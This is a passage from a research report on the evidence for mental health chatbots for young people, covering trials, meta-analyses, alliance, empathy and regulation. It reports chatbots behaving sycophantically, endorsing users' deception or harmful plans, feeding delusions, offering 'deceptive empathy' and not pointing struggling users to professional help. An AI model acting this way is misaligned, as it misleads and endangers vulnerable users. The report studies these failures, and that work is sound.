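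| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Kai's users improved by less than a point on each scale. More than half of their advantage over the waitlist group in anxiety came from that group getting worse. The trial ran from April to October 2025, and Israel was at war with Iran in June. Many students may therefore have had a bad few months, and Kai may have partly protected them. That would be useful, but it is different from curing an anxiety disorder. The students' initial scores were in the mild range on average, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a severe psychiatric disorder.

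Kai also outperformed group therapy on anxiety, but group therapy did no better than the waitlist. Students in group therapy attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, so poor attendance was not the reason. Group therapy did help with depression, and Kai's lead over it there was 0.65 points, too small to pass the researchers' stricter test of significance.

Some of the results for individuals look far better than the averages. Among students whose anxiety score was 10 or more at the start, 56.5 percent of Kai's users had dropped below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 7.3 percent of the waitlist. But this measure treats a drop from 10 to 9 the same as a drop from 18 to 2. The waitlist figure is also oddly low. Scores on such questionnaires fluctuate, and on the trauma questionnaire 54 percent of the high scorers on the waitlist fell below the cutoff without treatment.

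Only 64 percent of the students answered the questionnaires three months later. Among those who did, Kai's advantage over the waitlist remained. The students rated all the outcomes themselves, as Baranwal (2026) points out in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, and everyone knew which treatment they had received. The Jerusalem Post reports that the researchers worked with the company behind Kai. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the researchers' view that the app was "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

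Neither trial shows whether a purpose-built therapy chatbot is better than the general-purpose ones that most young people use. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They recruited 185 adults online, 147 of whom completed the first questionnaires and entered the analysis. One group used ChatMind, a generative chatbot that helps people identify a problem and find a small step toward solving it. Another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. Both groups were supposed to have nine conversations in three weeks. A third group did nothing.

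On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, ChatMind users did better than people who received no treatment by 0.47 standard deviations, and ChatGPT users did better by 0.44. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire, so even the benefit for depression is uncertain. Among ChatGPT users, 62 percent finished all nine conversations, compared with 39 percent of ChatMind users.

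This doesn't establish that the two chatbots are equally good. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 0.4, almost as large as the benefit of using either chatbot over doing nothing. The researchers had planned the trial as a pilot. Still, it doesn't support a company's claim that its therapy chatbot works better than ChatGPT, even though ChatMind's parent company also owns the app through which the team recruited some participants. The ChatGPT group used GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so a repeat with current models could come out differently. The participants were 38 on average, and none was in psychiatric treatment.

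Results have been weaker among patients waiting for care. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of Wysa with adults in London referred by the National Health Service for talking therapy. The researchers invited 625 patients. Of these, 99 consented and 76 entered the trial, but the researchers lost touch with 30 of them. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The remaining sample was so small that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but patients waiting for care may well respond differently from people who volunteer for chatbot studies.

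### Alliance scores

Therapeutic alliance is the bond and the agreement on goals between a patient and whoever delivers the treatment. Dartmouth reports that Therabot's users rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with human therapists. A review of reviews, *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, gives other chatbots an average of 3.36 out of 5 on a standard alliance questionnaire and 3.80 on the questions about the bond. Both scores are close to those for cognitive behavioral therapy with a person.

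Shoshani and colleagues found that students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai used it more and improved more. The alliance may not have caused the improvement, since students who already felt better may have rated the app more warmly. Lonely students spent about twice as long with Kai as other students (124 minutes a week against 61), and their anxiety fell further. All these scores come from adults who chose to talk to a chatbot, so they are not evidence of what such a bond means for a child.

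### What the pooled results show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Four recent ones bear on mental health chatbots:

- Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, looked at adolescents and young adults, whom they defined as people aged 15 to 39.
- Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, kept to trials that measured depression with the PHQ-9.
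- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, took only chatbots that were at least partly generative.
- Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, took only cognitive behavioral chatbots for adults.

In the table, a positive number favors the chatbot.

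| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Trials pooled | Standardized mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Mental distress | Up to 26 | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| Huang and colleagues | Depression | 11 | 0.46 | −0.10 to 1.02 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Depression, anxiety and other problems | 14 | 0.30 | 0.004 to 0.59 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Depression | 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
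| Yuan and colleagues | Anxiety | 8 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 |

The averages for depression and general distress all fall between 0.30 and 0.46, and the disagreement is mostly over how certain they are. Huang and colleagues report the highest average, but theirs is the only interval for depression that includes zero. They had few trials with conflicting results, and they used a statistical adjustment that widens the interval in such cases.

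They also calculated a prediction interval, which answers a more practical question. A confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average effect across all trials. A prediction interval shows where the true effect might lie in the *next* setting, say a clinic in Ohio with its own patients and its own chatbot. It therefore has to allow for real differences between settings as well as for chance:

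average ± t × √(variance between settings + squared standard error of the average)

Here t is a multiplier, a little above 2 for this number of trials. The interval runs from a large benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58. These figures imply about a one-in-six chance that a chatbot in a new setting would leave people no better off than the comparison group. The prediction interval for generative chatbots is wider, from a benefit of 1.67 to a harm of 0.85.

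That width is partly due to the variety of trials that Zhang and colleagues combined. In one, Chinese students practiced spoken English with a chatbot, and researchers measured their anxiety. In another, ChatGPT helped explain knee surgery to patients whose average age was 73. Trials like these provide little evidence about therapy. Feng and colleagues found consistent benefits for retrieval-based chatbots, which choose from prepared replies, but called the evidence on generative ones inconclusive. Both teams finished their searches a few weeks before Dartmouth published the Therabot results, so the evidence for generative chatbots is now somewhat stronger than either team could report.

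The gap on anxiety is harder to explain. Yuan and colleagues found practically no effect, while Feng and colleagues found an effect of 0.37. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarizes an 18-trial meta-analysis that found 0.19 for anxiety, which falls between the two, and 0.26 for depression. Five of Yuan and colleagues' ten trials compared the chatbot with a book or e-book, a tougher comparison than a waitlist, but that should have shrunk the effect on depression as well.

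A more likely explanation is that few of the programs had people enter the situations they feared, which behavioral treatment for anxiety depends on. Of the ten chatbots that Yuan and colleagues examined, only one, for people with irritable bowel syndrome, lists such exposure exercises among its components. The others mostly offered relaxation, mood tracking and ways of rethinking one's thoughts. If this explanation is right, better-designed chatbots could do more for anxiety, though they would still depend on users to report whether they had done the exercises. Kai's result for anxiety gives some grounds for optimism. Yuan and colleagues included neither that study nor the Therabot trial, even though they updated their search in August 2026.

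### From adults to children

The phrase "adolescents and young adults" in the title of Feng and colleagues' paper could mislead a parent. A trial qualified if more than half its participants were between 15 and 39, if their average age fell in that range, or if the study described them as adolescents and young adults. A trial of university students meets the first two conditions without including anyone under 18. Yuan and colleagues excluded minors, and Zhang and colleagues noted a lack of studies of young children.

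Some of the adult evidence probably carries over to older teenagers. A depressed 17-year-old has much in common with a depressed 19-year-old student, and both can read, type and reflect on their thoughts. The evidence is less applicable the younger the child is. Adults in these trials chose to seek help themselves, whereas a parent often makes that decision for a child. The trials also did not include coaching for parents, which matters most for younger children.

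*Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, a September 2026 review by Yang, Jin and colleagues, searched six databases, with no date limit, for studies of health chatbots that involved people under 19 or their caregivers. It found nine studies. Three of the chatbots used AI, and six of the studies had no comparison group. Only two were randomized trials, one about preventing tooth decay in toddlers and the other about vaccination against human papillomavirus. In both trials, parents used the chatbot rather than children.

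Four of the nine measured something close to mental health:

- *Adolescents' Well-being While Using a Mobile Artificial Intelligence–Powered Acceptance Commitment Therapy Tool* followed 10,387 users of Kai aged 14 to 18. Their average score on a 100-point well-being index rose from 39 to 54.
- A one-week pilot with 20 rural LGBTQ+ teenagers who were depressed and isolated found no significant change in either problem.
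- Forty teenagers with type 1 diabetes reported less distress about their illness after six weeks with a chatbot. Their blood sugar control stayed the same.
- In a study of 80 children who were about to have a medical procedure, those who used a chatbot to prepare were less anxious beforehand than those who did not.

The Kai study is by far the largest, but it had no comparison group, and its users had chosen to join. People who start at a low point tend to improve anyway, and those who find an app useless may stop answering its questions. In the later trial with Israeli students, Kai's users gained 6.5 points on the same index, less than half the 14-point rise in the larger study. The students were older and started from a higher score, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason for caution about the larger gain. The study of medical procedures is the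 only one of the four with a comparison group, but it concerned children's nervousness before an operation, which is not a mental disorder.

### Trials that the pediatric review left out

Yang and colleagues' list is incomplete. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* (Matheson, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports the randomized trial of a body-image chatbot that Yaacob and colleagues found. At least three more randomized studies tested Woebot in teenagers. One of them, *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* (2022), was a pilot to see whether the approach was practical, and compared Woebot with a waitlist. All the teenagers also received their usual care from a primary care provider.

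The most ambitious of the three took place at a children's hospital in Virginia. Patients aged 13 to 17 with depression or anxiety used a version of Woebot for teenagers or attended a skills group that a clinician led by video. Woebot Health announced in *First Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Woebot to Clinician-Led Psychotherapy* that its program was "non-inferior" at reducing depression, meaning that it was not worse than the group by more than a margin the researchers had set. Each treatment had two adverse events, none serious.

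This trial comes closer than any other study to the comparison the Harvard parents had in mind, and its result is encouraging. But it had no untreated group, so there is no way to tell whether both treatments worked or both groups of teenagers simply got better with time. The trial excluded patients with recent safety concerns or complicated diagnoses, and the company paid for it. Even Woebot Health's conference poster describes the program as a possible addition to clinical care, not a replacement. Another study, listed as completed in the registry entry *Digital Therapeutic vs Psychoeducation for Management of Mild to Moderate Depression*, compared Woebot with educational material in 246 people aged 16 and 17.

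The Woebot trials also say little about the generative chatbots that teenagers use now, because Woebot largely followed a script.

Newer research on minors has yet to fill the gap. In *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth*, Fujita, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to test a chatbot on 12- to 18-year-olds who were waiting to see a psychiatrist at four Japanese hospitals. Of 96 eligible patients, eight expressed interest and three gave initial consent. All three later withdrew or were excluded, so the trial ended without any data. The chatbot may not have been the main obstacle, because participants also had to attend weekly video assessments and keep a daily diary with a pen that measured how hard they pressed. But depressed teenagers often lack energy, and they may not take up a chatbot just because they face a long wait.

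Generative chatbots designed for teenagers are at an earlier stage. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one for ages 14 to 29 that helps users plan enjoyable activities, a standard treatment for depression. The researchers tested it on 48 simulated patients, and ten psychotherapists and trainees rated the sessions. On a scale from 0 to 6, the chatbot averaged 4.03 for how well it delivered the treatment and 5.90 for the safety of its messages. The raters mainly complained that it didn't question whether a plan was suitable or realistic. They also found the simulated patients unconvincing (2.75) and very easy to treat (1.23), so real teenagers would be a much harder test.

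No randomized trial appears to have tested a generative chatbot as a treatment for depression or anxiety in people under 18. Yaacob and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to say whether AI-based tools work for young people. The best-studied digital treatment in their review was online cognitive behavioral therapy guided by a human therapist.

### What would count as evidence for a 16-year-old

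To find out whether a chatbot works for 16-year-olds, researchers would need to run a trial much like those they have run with adults, but with teenagers who have a diagnosis. Half would use the chatbot, and half would get an active control such as therapist-guided online therapy. A clinician who didn't know which treatment each teenager had received would interview them all at the end and again six months or a year later. The results would then not rely on users' own ratings, and the later interview would show whether any benefit lasts.

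The trial would have to be fairly large. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the standardized mean difference. An effect of 0.35 requires about 130 people in each group, or 260 in total, which is close to the Woebot study's 246 participants. The difference might be only 0.2 against an active control, which would require about 400 in each group.

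Safety is harder to establish, because the worst outcomes are rare. If none of 130 teenagers who used a chatbot came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 43, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number treated. Ruling out a harm that affects one user in a thousand would take about 3,000 users, so regulators or researchers would have to keep monitoring a chatbot after its release. Their findings would apply only to the version they studied, and developers replace their models often.

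### What would count as evidence for a 7-year-old

Many 7-year-olds cannot type a paragraph about their feelings or reliably fill in a questionnaire like the PHQ-9, so testing a chatbot with them would require a different kind of study. Researchers would have to rely on ratings from parents and teachers and on observations of the children, preferably by people who didn't know which families had used the chatbot.

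For a child with violent tantrums, the most promising use of a chatbot may be to coach the parents, perhaps without talking to the child at all. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) is a descriptive study of how parents used one such program and what they thought of it. The next step would be to test whether the program reduces tantrums as well as an established parenting course does.

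## Empathy and the relationship with a therapist

Powell describes the "level of empathy expressed by the chatbot" as one of the parents' main concerns. People usually mean more by empathy than expressing it. A mother who hopes for an empathetic therapist probably wants the therapist to recognize what her daughter feels, even when the girl insists that she is fine. She wants the therapist to express concern, so that the girl knows someone has noticed. She may also want the therapist to feel a little sad when her daughter is sad. And she wants the therapist to act in her daughter's interest, which sometimes means telling the girl something she would rather not hear.

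A therapist can feel very little and still do good work, while a friend who shares a girl's misery can give her terrible advice. Chatbots are fairly good at recognizing feelings that users put into words, and they express concern fluently. Researchers dispute whether a language model can feel anything, but there is no good evidence that its kind words come from a feeling. Whether its replies serve the user's interest depends on how its developer trained it, and the developer may also want the user to keep chatting.

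Treatment clearly requires recognizing what the patient feels, because a therapist who mistakes shame for anger will work on the wrong problem. It also needs someone or something that acts in the patient's interest. Expressing concern doesn't treat anything by itself, but a child who feels no warmth may not come back. It is much less clear whether the therapist must actually feel concern, since a patient can judge only by what the therapist says and does.

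### How much the alliance matters

Therapy researchers mostly study this subject as the "therapeutic alliance". Welmers-van de Poll, Roest and colleagues (2017), in *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems*, trace the usual definition to the psychologist Edward Bordin. It includes the bond between client and therapist, agreement on goals, and agreement on the tasks that will achieve them. A girl might have a good bond with her therapist but a poor alliance if she wants help persuading her parents to let her change schools and the therapist wants her to return to her current one.

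There are two main ideas about why alliance helps. *Reflective functioning skills mediating the relationship between attachment security and therapeutic alliance* compares it to glue that holds the parts of a treatment together. On this view, a boy who trusts his therapist is more likely to attempt a frightening exercise, and the exercise makes him better. The other idea, which *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* attributes to Wampold and Imel, is that a genuine relationship itself makes people better, as do the expectation of improvement and the specific techniques. A chatbot could help in the first way if people trusted it enough, but it would have more trouble providing a genuine relationship.

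Young patients who have a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to have slightly better outcomes. *Meta-analysis of the prospective relation between alliance and outcome* (2018) pooled 28 studies of 2,419 young patients and found a correlation of 0.19, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of patients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average outcome, compared with 44 percent of those with a below-average one. *A three-level meta-analysis on the alliance-outcome association* (2023) covered 99 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. The correlation for adults is 0.28.

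Even this small link may exist partly because patients who are getting better tend to think well of their therapists. The evidence on timing is mixed. Some studies found that the alliance in the first few sessions predicts the outcome best, which suggests that the alliance comes before the improvement. Others, including earlier meta-analyses of young patients, found a stronger link later in treatment, when patients have had time to improve.

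A therapist who treats a child usually has to win over the parents as well. The 2023 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.13 between the parents' alliance with the therapist and the child's outcome. A teenager who talks to a chatbot in private gets no benefit from such an alliance, since her parents have no relationship with the chatbot. The link between alliance and outcome also tends to be stronger for younger children, the group with the least evidence about chatbots.

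Adults in chatbot trials have rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Correlations between alliance and outcomes suggest that a high score is a modestly good sign in human therapy, but they may not apply to chatbots. The score partly reflects agreement on goals, which is informative when a therapist could have disagreed. A general-purpose chatbot often accepts whatever goal the user brings, so it could score well on agreement without scrutinizing the goal.

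### Whether expressed empathy is enough

UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* opens with a girl lying awake at 2 a.m. over trouble with a friend. She doesn't want to wake her parents, so she tells a chatbot that she is too stressed to sleep. It offers sympathy and asks what is bothering her, and 20 minutes later she is calm enough to sleep. She would probably have gained nothing more that night if the chatbot had really felt sorry for her.

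*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), an interview study of LGBTQ+ people, reports that participants who liked AI said chatbots validated their emotions and let them vent. They often had no comparable support from other people. MindSite News reports that young people value anonymity and support without judgment. Saanvi Arora, a student who campaigns for better mental health care, told the site that young people may also like not having to worry that saying the wrong thing will bring the police to their home.

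*Risk and Refusal* (2026) cites research in which AI replies scored higher on measured empathy than replies from human peers. For *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), two raters with psychiatric training scored nine models' replies to 500 mental health conversations and found them safe and informative, but uneven in empathy. Some of the difference may be because human peers are an easier standard to beat than a clinician.

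The main argument against relying on expressed empathy is that it needs follow-up. The AI replies that outscored human peers on empathy also had less depth and asked fewer clarifying questions. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* (2025), from a California therapist training program, gave ChatGPT a perfect score for expressing concern but ranked it near the bottom overall because it did too little to follow up.

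Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in clinical trials. They rated the chatbots in 11 depression trials on how well each adapted its empathy to the user. People were more likely to complete the program when the chatbot was more responsive, but responsiveness was less consistently linked to improvement in their symptoms. Eleven trials are too few to be sure, but the result fits the idea that warmth keeps people in treatment while their improvement depends on something else.

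Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Mirror*, argue that chatbots tend only to reflect a patient's view back unless developers train them for clinical work. A therapist also deliberately departs from that view at times, so that the patient can see it as one among several. They call these departures "calibrated mismatches" and doubt that one would feel authentic coming from a program with no life of its own. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, go further and argue that a therapeutic alliance requires human characteristics, such as having an identity and something at stake.

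Another objection concerns honesty. Researchers at Brown University found that chatbots repeatedly broke professional standards even when instructed to use established forms of therapy, according to NR Times' *Study reveals ethical risks of using AI for mental health* (2026). One of their complaints was "deceptive empathy". *AI counselors cross ethical lines* gives "I hear you" as an example. Human therapists use stock phrases too, and a 17-year-old who knows she is talking to a program may not be deceived by one, but a 7-year-old easily could be. The same researchers describe what seems a much worse case, in which a chatbot reinforced a user's belief that her father wished she had never been born.

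Direct comparisons with human therapy don't isolate the effect of a real relationship. Cavalera and colleagues describe a trial with 104 women with anxiety disorders who lived in conflict zones. Both a chatbot and human therapy reduced their anxiety, and therapy reduced it more. But the women in therapy had three one-hour sessions a week, so the amount of treatment may have helped them as much as the person who gave it.

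### Warm replies that experts rejected

Trainers in suicide prevention use a test called the SIRI-2 to check whether people can tell good replies from bad ones. It contains 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies. In one item, a patient doubts that anyone cares whether he lives or dies. In one reply, the helper says he sounds isolated, and in the other, the helper asks why he thinks nobody cares. Test takers rate every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the sum of the differences between their ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better.

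In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave the test to three chatbots in mid-2024. All three rated the replies more favorably than the experts had, by an average of 0.86 points for ChatGPT, 0.73 for Gemini and 0.61 for Claude. Even so, Claude's final score of 36.7 (lower is better) was better than the 41.0 of counselors who had just finished suicide intervention training. ChatGPT's 45.7 was about the same as the score of doctoral students in clinical psychology, and Gemini's 54.5 was close to that of untrained school staff.

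A larger study gave nine models the same test and collected 27,000 ratings. Its data, in MachineWisdomAI's *Benchmarking Language Models for Clinical Safety*, show that every model was too lenient toward replies the experts considered inappropriate. Zuromski and colleagues report that the models consistently overrated replies that sounded warm or validating.

The scale explains only some of this leniency. When experts rate a reply close to −3, a model that misjudges it can hardly rate it any lower. For the same reason, models should underrate the best replies, and the two errors should roughly cancel out. But in the 2024 study, the experts' average across all replies was −0.20, while the chatbots' averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.67.

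The newest models in the larger study are now several generations old. Claude Opus 4 had the best result, 19.5, which is better than the experts' baseline of 32.5, so the test is too easy to show how much later models have improved. Rating a reply is also a different skill from writing one. The bias still matters because researchers often use one model to rate another's replies, and a model that overrates warmth could give a high score to a warm but harmful reply.

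### Why chatbots agree with their users

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between replies. People often prefer the reply that agrees with them, so this training makes chatbots more likely to agree. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree *sycophancy*, and *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) attributes it at least partly to these preferences.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 AI models. The models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. If people would take the user's side in 40 cases out of 100, the models would in about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to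 take responsibility in a conflict and repair the relationship.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants also became surer that they were right, yet they preferred the agreeable AI. This is another reason to be cautious about the RAND survey result that 91.7 percent of young users found chatbots' advice helpful. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a slower effect on how people experience each other's company, which could matter a great deal to a lonely teenager.

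People notice when a chatbot flatters them heavily. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) compared a highly sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. In conversations about moral questions, participants gave the first an average rating of 4.36 for uncritical agreement and the second 2.39. In conversations about personal matters, the averages were 4.56 and 3.04. Even the less sycophantic chatbot seemed fairly agreeable when the subject was personal, as it usually is when a teenager asks for emotional support.

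*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from much more extreme cases, in which chatbot use had fed people's delusions, and found that 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. The researchers chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary users. The study also counted reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user said, as a form of sycophancy. Counselors also do this to show they have understood, and it becomes a problem mainly when nothing else follows.

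### A 14-year-old who wants to stop going to school

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that all her friends hate her and that she is going to stop going to school.

A reply that only validates her feelings might tell her that this sounds incredibly painful, that she deserves friends who treat her well, and that it makes sense to stay away from people who hurt her. This acknowledges her feelings and expresses concern, but it also treats it as true, without asking any questions, that her friends hate her and that leaving school is the answer. She might well feel better that evening, but the next morning she would have one more reason to stay home. If she did, she would have no chance to find out whether she was wrong about her friends.

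A better reply could begin in almost the same way, by saying that this sounds painful and that not wanting to face them is understandable. Then it would ask what happened today. It might go on to ask whether anyone in the group has been kind to her lately, whether anyone is threatening or hurting her, whether an adult knows, and whether things ever feel so bad that she thinks about hurting herself. It shouldn't ask all five questions at once, because that would feel like an interrogation.

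The chatbot's next step should depend on her answers. If her friends went to the movies without her, it could help her think of other explanations and choose one friend to talk to tomorrow. If they have been sending her cruel messages for a month, her account may be accurate, and inviting her to question it would be unkind and useless. She would need an adult to deal with the bullying, and a day at home might be reasonable meanwhile. A chatbot that always contradicted her would do no better than one that always agreed, because neither would find out which situation she was in.

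Questions are also risky because she may hear them as disbelief and close the app, and a chatbot can't call her the next day. That is a good argument for starting with validation, but not for offering only validation.

Chatbots have failed simpler tests. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study in which researchers posed as teenagers with harmful plans, such as dropping out of school or dating an older teacher. *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives* reports that therapy and companion chatbots endorsed harmful suggestions in nearly a third of such scenarios.

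### The heaviest users

Surgo Health surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025, MindSite News reported. Surgo classed 9 percent of those who used AI as "emotionally entangled superusers". Young people who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in this group. Those who faced discrimination, money problems or a lack of support from family or community also tended to rely more on AI for emotional support. Eighteen percent of Black respondents used AI for such support at least weekly, compared with 6 percent of White respondents. About a third of young people were in a much more relaxed group that used AI without becoming closely involved with it.

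The 9 percent figure is the survey's closest measure of emotional dependence among young users, but it represents fewer than 100 people because one in five respondents didn't use AI. The label is also Surgo's own, not a clinical diagnosis. The survey doesn't show that AI made anyone dependent, since being bullied could itself lead a boy to turn to AI for company.

One randomized trial gives mixed evidence about cause and effect. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* summarizes this four-week study by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but the loneliness could have come first because they chose how much to use it.

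About half of the young people in Surgo's survey gave what the company's Hannah Kemp called "neutral to negative" answers about the support they got. Dissatisfaction was especially common among those who used AI in place of professional care. The overall result is far less favorable than RAND's but close to that of the English school survey, which also allowed a neutral answer.

In Surgo's survey, 41 percent of people who had turned to a chatbot because they were struggling said it had not suggested professional help. Those who sought support made up about 12 percent of users, or roughly 130 people, so the margin of error is at least 8 points, and their recollections may be incomplete. Even so, if the girl awake at 2 a.m. were awake every night for a month, replies that soothed her but never mentioned a doctor would not serve her interest.

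### Whether feeling helped delays care

Zuromski and colleagues worry that a chatbot's warmth could lead young people to believe they are already getting enough help. A depressed boy who feels better after each conversation might put off telling his parents, and his depression could get worse in the meantime. The reviewers think teenagers may be particularly susceptible because they care so much about connection and approval. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis.

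Using a chatbot might also make a child more likely to see a therapist, because describing a problem to a chatbot could be practice for describing it to a person. Cavalera and colleagues report a trial with 60 participants in which 93 percent of those who used a chatbot entered care within three months, compared with 70 percent of the control group. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error on that 23-point difference is about 19 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 42 points. Researchers also provided the chatbot as part of the study, and a teenager who confides in ChatGPT or a companion chatbot may get no encouragement to seek care.

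One-time surveys can't distinguish between these possibilities, and no study has followed young chatbot users over time to see whether they seek care earlier or later than they otherwise would.

Zuromski and colleagues suggest that researchers could begin by following high-risk teenagers, for example after a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and sending them short surveys several times a day about their mood and whom they had turned to for support. With the teenagers' permission, the researchers could compare the answers with the chatbot conversations and record who later got treatment.

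## Professional approval, privacy and the rules that apply

The parents in the Harvard survey wanted a medical professional's recommendation for any AI therapy their children used, and a guarantee of confidentiality and privacy. Powell doesn't report what sort of recommendation they had in mind, or from whom the conversations should be private. One parent may be thinking of her own pediatrician, while another may assume that a government agency has tested the product as it would a medicine.

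### What approval could mean

A pediatrician who recommends a chatbot is judging what suits one child, and can see that child again if things go badly. A professional association gives general advice and rarely endorses specific products. Clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, means the agency has reviewed one product for one use. A license permits a person to treat patients, and the state board that grants it can revoke it.

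The pediatrician's recommendation is the easiest of these to get, but the pediatrician has little to base it on. There seem to be no randomized trials of generative chatbots as a treatment for depressed or anxious minors, and there is no official list to consult. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association asked for a public register of the digital mental health tools the agency has cleared.

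A careful recommendation would be narrow. For the 12-year-old who is afraid of her classmates, a pediatrician might suggest a particular program of exercises to use until therapy starts, explain to her parents what it can't do, and book another appointment in three weeks. A pediatrician who just said "Try ChatGPT" would also be giving a medical professional's recommendation, but a much less useful one.

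### What the professional associations advise

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the popularity of chatbots partly to a shortage of providers and to insurance problems that leave people without other options. It advises against relying on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy and calls for specific safeguards for children and teenagers.

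The American Psychiatric Association, which is separate and represents physicians, has been at least as cautious. Its representative at the FDA meeting, Brooke Trainum, said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. That judgment was strict given Dartmouth's trial of Therabot eight months earlier, though the trial was small and compared Therabot only with a waitlist.

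In April 2026 the American Medical Association urged Congress to strengthen safeguards for chatbots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that doctors screen patients for depression and suicide risk every year from age 12. Those checkups are an obvious time to ask whether a child confides in a chatbot.

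Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory went further than the associations, calling all the major chatbots "fundamentally" unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health (Axios, *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support*, 2025). The models have changed since then, but the more recent tests with simulated teenagers still found serious failures.

Some patients use chatbots without waiting for their clinicians' advice. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a survey in which 35 percent of psychologists said they had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional.

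### What the FDA has cleared

By November 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. A year later it still had not authorized any mental health chatbot, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

Advertising can obscure whether a chatbot has passed FDA review. GAO reports that two companies advertise that their chatbots have received an FDA designation. The designation speeds up the agency's review of a product for a narrow medical use, but the product can still fail.

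The FDA does clear other kinds of mental health software. In October 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription smartphone app for the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. The app is for patients aged 18 and older and supplements care from a clinician (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista*). The FDA has also authorized software that helps clinicians assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and diagnose autism.

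Whether software counts as a medical device depends mostly on what its maker intends it to do. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, so the chatbot needs no FDA clearance, even if a depressed teenager uses it that way. Many apps stay outside the rules by promising "wellness" instead of treatment. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, told the FDA's advisers that this distinction is flawed because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

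### AI therapy on the market without clearance

The FDA can now knowingly allow an AI therapy service onto the American market without authorizing it. Under a pilot program called TEMPO, manufacturers can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while they collect data on how their devices perform. The program covers conditions including depression and anxiety.

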